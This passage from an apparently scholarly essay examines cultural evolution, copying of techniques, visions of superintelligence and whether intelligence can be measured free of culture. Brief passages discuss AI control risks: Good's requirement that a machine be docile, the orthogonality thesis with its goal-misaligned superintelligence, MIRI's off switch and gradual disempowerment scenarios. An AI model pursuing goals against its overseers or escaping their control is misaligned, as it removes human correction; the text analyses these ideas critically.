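Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the Tasmanian evidence. The link between skill and population depends on how people choose whom to copy. If everyone copies the most common way of doing things, or only their own parents, a larger population brings no advantage. Studies of small societies suggest that children often learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had calculated that copying parents some of the time would slow the change without moving the threshold. But in his equation for this case, he in effect assumes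 that children who copy a parent become, on average, as skilled as that parent, which seems optimistic for a skill that everyone finds hard to copy.

Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people who lose skill at a technique don't have to give it up. They could practise more, or a smaller population might well keep using a poorly made net that caught 90 fish a day instead of 100.

Their most damaging objection is that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making only one kind of artefact, the bone point, which is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. (Henrich calls the canoes crude, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy.) Many of the other missing tools may never have been used on the island. Even the evidence that Tasmanians once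 fished is in dispute, because the fish bones might have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replied that people went on hunting seals after the fish bones disappeared, and that if Tasmanians had never developed a useful technique, that would also need explaining.

The general prediction hasn't done well either. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and the other six found no such effect. Laboratory results support Henrich more. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that techniques are more likely to accumulate in larger groups, but also in groups whose members are only partly connected, so group size is probably not the only factor.

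Tasmania is therefore a weak example of skills dying out because too few people were learning them. The Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case of people losing valuable techniques when teaching was interrupted. In the nineteenth century an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit there, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They presumably remembered what a kayak looked like, and all of these tools would have been very useful, but they went without them for decades until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them the skills again.

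### Copying mistakes

So far the evidence mostly counts against the obstruction claim. But if people can copy a good technique without understanding it, they can copy a bad one the same way. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the useless steps were easy to spot, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children usually copied them anyway.

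In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) used the Lille wheel to study how bad ideas survive. They gave most of their 200 new participants a theory before their five tries. Depending on the group, the theory was correct, covered only one of the two factors, or was misleading. The misleading theory was that the wheel goes faster when the horizontal weights are closer to the axle than the vertical ones. A control group received no theory. Everyone could earn more by building a faster wheel, and the researchers again told participants the exact speed of their wheels.

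None of the 40 people in the control group ended up believing the misleading theory, but 30 per cent of those who had received it did. They had tried about as many different wheels as everyone else, nearly five each. But most of those wheels were variations on the design implied by the theory, so they rarely tried one that could have revealed its flaw. Their wheels also got faster over the five tries, which may have made the theory look better than it was.

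Another result from the same experiment supports the role of culture. Nobody in the control group worked out the correct theory, even after five tries, while 45 per cent of those who received it still held it at the end. People who understand how something works have often inherited the explanation as well as the thing itself.

The participants were mostly students working alone from written instructions, and a group might have corrected its mistakes sooner. But professional engineers can get stuck too. Derex and colleagues mention that early designers of aircraft gas turbines attached each blade to the central disc too near the hot part of the blade. The disc overheated, so they had to make it from a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel. Almost ten years passed before anyone solved the problem by moving the attachment point further away.

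### Why the benefit and the cost go together

It can be sensible to keep useless steps. Suppose a recipe has ten one-hour steps, eight of them necessary, and the cook doesn't know which. Leaving out a step at random saves an hour, but four times in five it spoils the food. Unless the food is worth very little, the cook should follow the whole recipe. Experimenting with manioc is even harder, because the harm from skipping a necessary step may take years to appear.

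A cook who knows what each step does can safely leave out the two useless ones. Understanding also helps when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who don't know why a technique works may be unable to adapt it to new materials or a new place. When Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa, they did not take all the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and cyanide poisoning from badly prepared manioc is still a problem in parts of the continent.

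The obstruction claim is right that custom slows the revision of techniques, but wrong to treat this as a separate force from the one that supplies them. Faithful copying preserves useful steps that people could not have worked out for themselves, along with useless ones. Explanations and careful tests can help people drop the useless steps, but weakening custom alone may make them drop useful ones too. If Nelida had talked Mrs. A in Los Molinas out of her belief about cold water without convincing her about microbes, Mrs. A might well have stopped boiling her water.

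## Visions of superintelligence and what they say about culture

If people get most of their techniques from one another, a technology free of culture would need to get its techniques from somewhere else, and superintelligent machines are the usual candidate. But most well-known writers on superintelligence do not predict that technology will become free of culture, and some expect machines to inherit culture. None of them clearly makes all five claims of the linear-progress narrative.

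### One path or one destination

Many visions of superintelligence start from a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

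Good's claim is about one sequence of inventions, not technology in general. It also holds only if improvements do not become much harder to find. If the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's ability, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the machines improve for ever but never gain more than 20 points in total. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, leaves open whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion or fizzle out. It cites an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But it also notes that a laboratory could multiply its artificial researchers by about that much within hours by taking computing power from other work.

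The inventor Ray Kurzweil applies the claim that progress has a direction to the whole history of the universe. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divides that history into six epochs, which run from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to a merger of human and machine intelligence, and end with intelligence spreading through the universe. As *Making AI Inevitable* explains, Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but he thinks another takes over each time, which produces "a cascade of S-curves" and exponential growth overall.

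The same paper cites a forerunner of Kurzweil, the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal mining, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He thought coal output doubled about every ten years. At that rate, people would have mined about 4,000 times as much coal in 2020 as in 1900, but they mined roughly ten times as much. Kurzweil could reply that coal was only one technology and that others took over from it. This is fair, but it makes his law hard to test, because a slowdown in any one technology does not count against it.

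Bostrom needs only an endpoint and leaves the route to it open. He uses "technological maturity" for a level of productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved", which is roughly where his completion conjecture leads. Genewein and colleagues also combine several routes with a single scale, which ends in "Universal AI", a theoretical agent that would get the highest possible score on a formal measure of intelligence. The four routes towards it are more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a shorter essay from November, covers the same four under headings that include "The many roads to ASI".

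The heads of the two leading AI companies write as if technology could develop in only one direction. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2025 that technological progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, but is really "one smooth curve". Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects a "compressed 21st century", in which AI helps biologists achieve in five to ten years what would otherwise have taken them fifty to a hundred. He treats medical progress as a known course that people can complete faster, and leaves out the possibility that AI would lead researchers to a different kind of medicine.

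### What slows technology down

The investor Marc Andreessen gives the most forceful version of the obstruction claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He counts the precautionary principle among the ideas that hold humanity back, and he calls it a form of murder when people die because others blocked an AI that could have saved them. *The Stories We Govern By* quotes his belief that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". Yet Andreessen also calls markets "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", and he wants people to admire ambition and achievement. Markets and admiration are both parts of culture, so he is asking for a different culture, and like Ayres he groups the parts he approves of with technology.

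Amodei's version is milder. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists several limits on even a very intelligent machine, including slow experiments, missing data and "constraints from humans". He thinks regulation and misplaced fears have reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. But he also says a well-designed AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get round such constraints, so he wants AI to respect at least some of them.

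The critical blog post *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics* (Riley, 2024) quotes Amodei's definition of the AI he has in mind, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than people and can run as millions of copies. If developing a drug took one year of thinking and nine years of trials and approvals, thinking 100 times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over nine. As machines speed up the thinking, waiting for institutions and physical processes accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay.

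Kurzweil hardly needs the claim that culture obstructs progress. In his account, computing power kept growing through two world wars and the Great Depression. If those events barely slowed it, custom probably did not slow it much either.

### What would be left of culture

The roboticist Hans Moravec comes close to reversing the endpoint claim. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would learn to maintain and improve themselves without human help, and that culture could then "evolve independently of human biology and its limitations". He borrowed the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's suggestion that the first living things were clay crystals and that the molecules of heredity later took over from them. Moravec compared human bodies to the clay and culture to the molecules, since culture would continue without human bodies.

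Kurzweil thinks that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". Altman writes in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that people are more capable than their ancestors because of what earlier generations built, not because of genetic change. He calls society itself "a form of advanced intelligence". His account is close to what researchers on cumulative culture say, and he expects AI to add to what people inherit from earlier generations.

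Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI could improve itself, one of which resembles human culture. An AI might rewrite its own code, which they compare to genetic evolution. It might produce proofs, papers and software that later systems learn from, which they compare to cultural evolution. Or a group of AIs might divide the work among themselves. To illustrate the benefit of dividing work, they say that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had every relevant book.

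Their definition of superintelligence also depends on culture. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010. They fix a date because better textbooks and tools make people more capable, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. If the experts could use any technology, they could pass the test by first building a superintelligence.

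Some writers treat superintelligence as social from the start. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that general AI may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any one model. *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports a talk by the economist Glen Weyl, who thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. The disagreement is partly about how to define superintelligence. A city can do far more than any of its inhabitants, but Genewein and colleagues would not call it superintelligent, because they require a system to outdo large groups of experts.

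Universal AI is the closest thing to a culture-free machine in any of these texts. In theory, it could start with no inherited knowledge and learn everything from its own experience, but Genewein and colleagues stress that it is incomputable. Real machines could only approximate it, and the machines they describe would learn a great deal from what people and other machines had already produced.

Amodei thinks that culture would survive and that the values of one fictional society would win. In Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, a man from a peaceful civilization called the Culture beats the emperor of a brutal empire at a game that reflects each player's view of life. Amodei considers the Culture's values "a winning strategy" in reality too, because fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy appeal to basic human intuitions and their effects accumulate.

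Banks chose who won the game, so the novel is not evidence that values converge. The survey evidence is mixed at best. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have moved apart on several questions about personal freedom, which Amodei would presumably count under autonomy. But his claim is about the long run and may still be right, in which case the values countries converged on would be culture-free in content.

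### Why intelligence need not remove inherited goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If this is right, a superintelligence would not necessarily reason its way past the values its makers gave it. One of his examples is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

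The argument for the thesis is that planning takes a goal as given. The sand-counting machine might understand that people find its project pointless, but this would give it a reason to stop only if it already had a goal that stopping would serve, such as winning human approval. Some philosophers will object that anyone who fully grasped certain moral truths would feel moved to act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine might lack whatever is needed to grasp such truths and still be extremely good at planning.

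The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. A machine trained on human writing may well end up with fairly human goals. Bostrom also allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal. The thesis is compatible with Amodei's prediction because he appeals to shared human intuitions and the effects of competition, not to intelligence alone.

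The thesis removes one argument for the endpoint claim but does not disprove it. Greater intelligence alone does not free a machine from its makers' culture. Its goals might come from cultural sources, either instructions that people wrote or patterns in human text, or from an accident of training that reflects nobody's values. An accidental goal would be culture-free in origin, but few people would want to call a machine whose only goal involved sand the endpoint of technological progress.

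### Inevitability as politics

Critics of these visions mostly object that they present the future as settled. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that powerful people work to make superintelligence seem inevitable. When technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us". Forecasts usually put human-level AI five to twenty years away, which according to O'Sullivan is near enough to justify huge investments and far enough away to put off accountability. The forecasts also draw money and researchers away from other kinds of AI research, and so help to make themselves true.

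O'Sullivan traces the idea's history from Cold War strategists through online groups of futurists to the boardrooms of AI companies. One of his main episodes is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. He takes this to show that the company's mission gave way to its funder's interests. The episode is decent evidence about who held power at OpenAI, but it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence is coming.

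O'Sullivan also points out that, since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That history was a better reason for doubt when he wrote than it is now. Genewein and colleagues record in their revised paper that, in the following year, AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

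*The Compulsory Imaginary* relies on close reading. It compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, with Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same four moves in both. Each author

- disclaims the role of prophet and then makes prophecies;
- presents advanced AI as the next step in a story that was already under way;
- admits that there are risks but keeps the optimistic picture; and
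- makes firms like his own seem necessary without presenting them as businesses.

Since the two companies compete and have reasons to sound different, the paper attributes the similarity at least partly to the position they share.

Two essays are not much evidence for that explanation. Good had no AI company to promote when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and neither did the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge when he declared the singularity inevitable in 1983. Altman and Amodei may have picked up this way of talking from these earlier writers. The explanation fits the fourth move better, because people who run a firm have an obvious reason to make it look indispensable.

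*The Stories We Govern By* reads one text from each of three groups: those who want to speed AI up (Andreessen), those who fear extinction (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and those who concentrate on present harms (the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR). The paper argues that all three kinds of story treat the future of AI as fixed, including the one told by some critics who think AI's harms are too deeply rooted for regulation to help. This seems wrong about MIRI, which calls for an international "off switch" that would be pointless if nobody could stop AI. MIRI treats it as close to certain that a misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster if somebody built one. DAIR, by the paper's own account, also thinks people can refuse harmful systems.

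The paper also cites an earlier comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their plans differed along cultural, political and economic lines.

*Making AI Inevitable* distinguishes the strong view that AI is bound to transform society from the weaker view that it probably will. Bostrom holds the weaker view. Vinge's case for the strong view came to include the assumption that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because the advantage would be so great. That may be true of companies and governments now, but laws and treaties sometimes change their incentives, so a prediction that depends on competition cannot be as certain as one that depends only on physics.

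### Society's response

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more directly to the accuracy of such forecasts. He mainly criticizes scenarios in which people slowly lose control to AI, such as the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the objection also applies to many optimistic visions. In these scenarios, each change reinforces the next, and hardly anyone notices and fights back. One model of a self-improving AI explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

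Jedlička lists several things that could change the course of events. People might form movements for and against AI, and countries might adopt it at different speeds. Some users will become attached to it, while others will resist because they feel pushed. People can also act on an expectation before anything has happened. For example, if enough depositors believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity.

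Leaving out these reactions weakens the forecast, but including them would not necessarily slow the predicted progress. Jedlička's own history of weapons includes the Manhattan Project, whose success led governments to spend far more on military science. Some forecasters do consider resistance. Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown, for example after accidents or a public backlash, among seven possible bottlenecks, but add that economic pressure and rivalry between countries might override it.

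*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases its forecast on slow adoption. It treats progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society as separate processes. Methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades, because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be a major one.

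They accept the part of the obstruction claim that says culture slows the adoption of technology, but they regard this as an ordinary part of how technology spreads, and often useful. In one of their examples, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Doctors who adopt such a tool slowly have time to find this out. Delay helps in this way only if people use the time to learn. The British Navy's 194-year delay in adopting citrus protected nobody, because the navy did not spend those years finding out whether citrus was safe.

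The events of 2026 count against one part of their case. They expected AI to far surpass people at relatively few tasks, and research mathematics now looks like such a task. But a computer cannot check a change to a hospital's routine the way it can check a proof, so fast progress in mathematics is compatible with slow adoption where mistakes injure people.

### Seaver's objection to the critics

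The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who did fieldwork among the developers of music recommendation systems, objects that many critics defend culture against algorithms as if culture were warm and particular and algorithms cold and general. This accepts the separation claim, which the same critics usually reject. In *Algorithms as Culture* (2017), Seaver argues that algorithmic systems are themselves cultural because they consist partly of what people do with them. Developers have ideas about why people listen to music, disagree about those ideas, and keep adjusting the system to fit them. Seaver later wrote that anyone who cannot see a human in the loop should "look for a bigger loop".

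This objection partly applies to O'Sullivan. He contrasts an abstract idea of intelligence, "divorced from culture or politics", with projects rooted in communities, such as Indigenous organizations that treat data as a shared resource and require collective consent for its use. But he also calls talk of superintelligence "a cultural product", which is Seaver's point. An AI company has its own history, loyalties and ideas about a good life. It differs from the Indigenous organizations in the values it serves and the people it answers to, and O'Sullivan's political argument depends only on that difference.

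Seaver's argument shows that people's views affect how a system is created and how it runs day to day, but not that everything the system produces reflects those views. Training produces some behaviour that nobody intended, and a correct proof is correct whatever the system's makers believed.

### Whom a vision serves and whether it is true

The critics charge that a vision serves its authors' interests or that it is false, and the two charges are easy to confuse. *The Compulsory Imaginary* sets the second charge aside and examines how people outside the companies could contest the vision. O'Sullivan mostly makes the first charge too, and he says his proposals, such as giving workers a say in how software manages them, do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Jedlička, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that certain forecasts are unlikely to come true.

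Evidence that a prediction serves the interests of the person making it is only weak evidence that the prediction is false. An executive might, for example, have a 95 per cent chance of announcing that superintelligence is coming if it is, and a 90 per cent chance if it is not, because the announcement attracts investors either way. Someone who had put the chance of superintelligence coming at 50 per cent should raise that estimate only to about 51 per cent after hearing the announcement. The executive's interest is a good reason to give the announcement little weight, but it does not justify believing the opposite.

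People also use the charge of self-interest to support opposite conclusions. O'Sullivan thinks executives who warn about AI gain authority by doing so. Andreessen, quoted in *Making AI Inevitable*, thinks some of these executives want regulation to keep out competitors. Even if both are right about the motives, the warnings could still be sound.

The first charge can count against the second. If O'Sullivan is right that the prophecy draws in money and talent, then the prophecy makes superintelligence more likely. But superintelligence would then not be inevitable, because it might not happen if investors stopped believing in it.

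## Can intelligence be measured independently of culture?

Placing superintelligence at the end of a line requires a way to measure how far along the line other minds are. A scale that favoured one culture's habits would only measure how close a mind comes to that culture's idea of cleverness. Psychologists have been trying to make a neutral scale for people since the 1930s, and AI researchers have more recently tried to make one for machines.

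### From culture-free to culture-fair

In 1940 the psychologist Raymond Cattell published what he called a "culture-free" intelligence test. He wanted to measure people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which he later called fluid intelligence, separately from what they had already learned, or crystallized intelligence. Its puzzles are wordless. Test-takers continue a series of drawings, pick out the drawing that doesn't belong, or fill the gap in a pattern.

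Cattell's 1949 handbook still had "Culture Free" in its title, but the test later became the Culture Fair Intelligence Test, a more modest name. A culture-free test would give the same score whatever a person had learned from others, while a culture-fair one only has to avoid giving any group much of an advantage. Using puzzles without words may help make a test fairer. One group averaged 96 on Cattell's test and between 87 and 92 on three more conventional ones. But their scores on Cattell's test correlated about as strongly with the verbal half of a standard test (0.62) as with the non-verbal half (0.63). Performance on wordless and verbal puzzles evidently depends partly on something they have in common, which could be ability, upbringing or both.

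Even a sorting puzzle depends on an idea of what counts as a good answer. In the 1970s the psychologist Joseph Glick described how Kpelle farmers in Liberia sorted everyday objects into groups. They put a knife with an orange, because a knife cuts an orange, and said that a wise man would do it that way. When a researcher finally asked how a fool would do it, they put the foods in one pile and the tools in another, which is the answer a test-maker would have wanted.

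### The Flynn effect

Raven's Progressive Matrices, from 1936, looked like the best candidate for a neutral test. Each question shows a pattern of shapes with a piece missing, and the person chooses the piece that completes it. Schools don't teach this, so one might expect scores to stay much the same across generations.

The Dutch army gave 40 of the 60 questions in Raven's Progressive Matrices to nearly every 18-year-old man in the country. The share who got more than 24 right rose from 31 per cent in 1952 to 46 per cent in 1962, 63 per cent in 1972 and 82 per cent in 1982. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average rose by about 21 IQ points in thirty years. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, published these figures in 1987 along with gains from thirteen other countries, and the rise in scores is now called the Flynn effect.

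It is hard to believe that people became that much more intelligent. By the standards of 1982, the average conscript of 1952 had an IQ of 79, which psychologists would call borderline, yet his generation ran the country well. The gain would also multiply the number of people with IQs over 150 by about sixty, but Flynn looked for signs of a Dutch renaissance and found none. He concluded at the time that the tests measured a kind of abstract problem-solving only weakly linked to intelligence.

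### Why the scores rose

The change was too fast for genes to explain. Norwegian scores rose for men born between 1962 and 1975, then fell for men born later. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same rise and fall among brothers. Something in people's surroundings must have changed, but researchers disagree about what.

The psychologist Richard Lynn argued that better nutrition was the main cause of the rise in test scores. Better-fed children grow taller, and their brains may develop better too. But Dutch men whose mothers went hungry while pregnant in the famine of 1944–45 scored as well on Raven's test at about 19 as men from places that escaped it. This is evidence against an effect of hunger before birth, but not against an effect of years of poor food in childhood.

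Schooling raises IQ scores. When Norway extended compulsory education from seven years to nine, men's scores at 19 rose by nearly four points for each extra year of school. But schooling doesn't easily explain why scores in many countries rose more on Raven's test than on vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly. Familiarity with tests probably also helped, but practice usually adds only a few points.

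Flynn's later explanation was that people had learned to see the world through "scientific spectacles". Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, an American in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that gets full marks is that both are mammals. People who are used to putting things in abstract categories and reasoning about situations they have never met find it easier to treat a row of shapes as an instance of a rule. In 2013, Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum gave a more detailed version, arguing that recent generations are better at matching items that look nothing alike but play the same part in a pattern.

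Flynn and the economist William Dickens also suggested how a small change could have a large effect. After television made basketball popular, more people played. Each player then faced better opponents and had to improve, which raised the standard again. Abstract thinking may have spread in a similar way once more jobs and hobbies rewarded it.

These explanations have different consequences for the neutrality of Raven's test. If food caused the gains, the test could still be neutral, just as a tape measure could stay accurate while Dutch conscripts grew taller over those years. If the cause was a habit of mind that people pick up from school, work and each other, the test partly measures that habit. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five sets of data and found that in all of them, the pattern of gains across different parts of the tests did not fit a simple rise in the underlying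 abilities. Two people from different generations with the same score may therefore not have the same abilities, and comparing people from very different cultures carries a similar risk.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that doesn't involve human test-takers at all. They wanted it to apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine, without bias towards a particular culture or species. They defined an agent's universal intelligence as

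Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

Here *π* is the agent, defined by its rule for choosing what to do given everything that has happened so far. An environment, *μ*, is anything that responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose rewards add up to at most 1. *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Σ means adding up the results for every environment in *E*, and Υ is the final score.

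The factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> gives simpler environments more weight, in line with the old advice to prefer simple hypotheses. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. Some weighting of this kind is also needed to keep the sum finite, because there are infinitely many environments.

The formula doesn't refer to people, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. *K* therefore depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs.

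### Reversing the ranking

Suppose the only environments are two simple games, Copy and Opposite. Each turn, the agent sees a black or white light and presses a black or white button. Copy rewards the agent for pressing the colour it has just seen, and Opposite rewards it for pressing the other colour. Agent A is good at Copy and agent B is good at Opposite.

Machine P happens to have a short instruction for copying, so its shortest programs are 2 bits long for Copy and 4 bits long for Opposite, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/16. Machine Q has a short instruction for reversing colours, so its lengths and weights are the other way round.

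| Agent | Reward in Copy | Reward in Opposite | Score with machine P | Score with machine Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.131 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.150 | 0.225 |

For example, A's score with machine P is 0.9/4 + 0.3/16, or about 0.244. A ranks as more intelligent than B with machine P but less intelligent with machine Q, although neither agent has changed.

The usual defence is that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. Any of these machines can run another's programs through an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, switching machines adds at most *c* bits to an environment's complexity, which is a negligible share of the total for very complicated environments. But the formula uses *K* as an exponent, so *c* extra bits can divide an environment's weight by as much as 2<sup>*c*</sup>. For a 200-bit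 interpreter, which is very short for a program, that is a factor of about 10<sup>60</sup>.

Switching reference machines can change which agent comes first. The heights of the two halves of the bridge at Laufenburg also depended on an arbitrary choice, the zero level. But switching from the German zero to the Swiss one adds the same amount to every height in the town, so it doesn't change which of two towers is taller.

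### Bad universal priors

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much damage a badly chosen machine can do to AIXI, the formal version of the Universal AI at the end of DeepMind's scale. AIXI uses the same weights as its prior, or starting beliefs about which environment it is in.

In one of their constructions, the machine gives most of the weight to environments where any departure from a fixed routine leads to "hell", a state in which rewards stop forever. An agent with this prior will stick to the routine as long as it yields some minimum reward. It never learns that hell doesn't exist, because it would have to leave the routine to find out. The students given a misleading theory of the Lille wheel got stuck in much the same way.

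An agent that only predicts receives the same data whatever its prior, and with enough data its predictions become accurate whichever reference machine is used. An agent that acts partly chooses its own data, so more experience may not correct a bad prior.

Leike and Hutter also concluded that an agent that is perfect by one machine's standard can score close to the minimum by another's, and that any routine a computer can follow will score close to the maximum by some machine's standard. They proved that when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environments reward the first agent's choice and others reward the second's. Any ranking of agents therefore depends on how the environments are weighted.

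One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine in good faith. A simple, natural machine has no special instructions for hell, and adding them would take a long program. This seems reasonable as practical advice, and the extreme results probably don't apply to any machine a mathematician would propose. But calling a machine simple requires a way to measure simplicity, which raises the same problem. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid this problem by asking which machines are easiest, on average, for other machines to imitate. He proved that this method gives no definite answer for the full set of universal machines.

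Machines that seem natural also have histories. Alan Turing based his 1936 machine on a person calculating with a pencil on squared paper, like the paper in a child's arithmetic book. The choice of machine is a convention, and unlike most conventions in physics, it can affect the result, though the origin of Turing's machine is no reason to think the measure favors English schoolchildren.

### Progress on DeepMind's scale

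The scale in *From AGI to ASI* comes from Legg and Hutter's measure, and both men worked on the paper. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless call their use of the score "not literal". Nobody can calculate the score, because *K* is not computable. Genewein and colleagues need it only to support the idea that AI can become more intelligent by doing well on an ever wider range of tasks.

They say people often treat the choice of reference machine as irrelevant in theory, but that it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible "from interesting sources" and training a predictor on it. That would probably work well, but it replaces an arbitrary machine with somebody's judgement of what is interesting, and much of the data would be human writing.

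They also consider restricting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". If everyone agrees on a list of tasks, and one system beats another at all of them, it ranks higher however anyone weights them. The study's informal definition of superintelligence works roughly like this, because it covers virtually all tasks of human interest. A system could meet that standard without any culture-free scale, but the list would come from human interests, which vary between cultures and change over time.

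The study therefore gives some support to the picture of AI progress as a line, but only where progress means getting better at tasks. Genewein and colleagues do not cover legal and regulatory constraints or the question of how thriving humans fit into a world of advanced AI. They call that question more important and more difficult than questions about how AI societies are organized. A civilization's position on their scale does not depend on how well it answers the question about humans.

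### ARC-AGI and core knowledge

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that a useful test of intelligence has to cover a particular range of tasks rather than be universal. For general AI, he thought this should be the range of tasks humans can do. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge. He considered skill alone poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can increase it with enough training data.

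Comparing people with machines on this definition requires tasks that draw on the same starting knowledge. Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, uses puzzles that look rather like Raven's. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each puzzle in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old ones is of limited use. People take a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

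The rules are supposed to use only "core knowledge", a term from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke for systems that humans have from birth or develop very early without teaching. Chollet's list covers objects (for instance, that they hold together and still exist when hidden), agents with goals, numbers, and basic geometry. Where Cattell had tried to leave learned knowledge out of his test, Chollet tried to state exactly what knowledge his test relies on, which is an improvement because other people can check the list.

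Some of the evidence for core knowledge is good. In 2006 Spelke and others reported a study of the Munduruku, who live in the Brazilian Amazon. Many of the participants had little or no schooling. They saw six pictures at a time and had to find the one that broke a geometrical rule, such as the only curved line among straight ones. They were right about two thirds of the time, compared with the one time in six expected from guessing.

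But the Munduruku did badly when the rule involved a transformation such as a mirror image, and ARC puzzles often involve reflecting or rotating a shape. The Munduruku also have no words for exact numbers above about five. In an earlier study they could compare large groups of dots fairly accurately but had trouble with exact subtraction with numbers beyond four or five. Some ARC puzzles require counting further than that. Counting words are a cultural invention, even though most people alive today have learned some. Case and Danger call the concepts in ARC "near-universal", which is probably right and is a claim about fairness more than innateness. Cattell made much the same retreat when he went from "culture-free" to "culture-fair".

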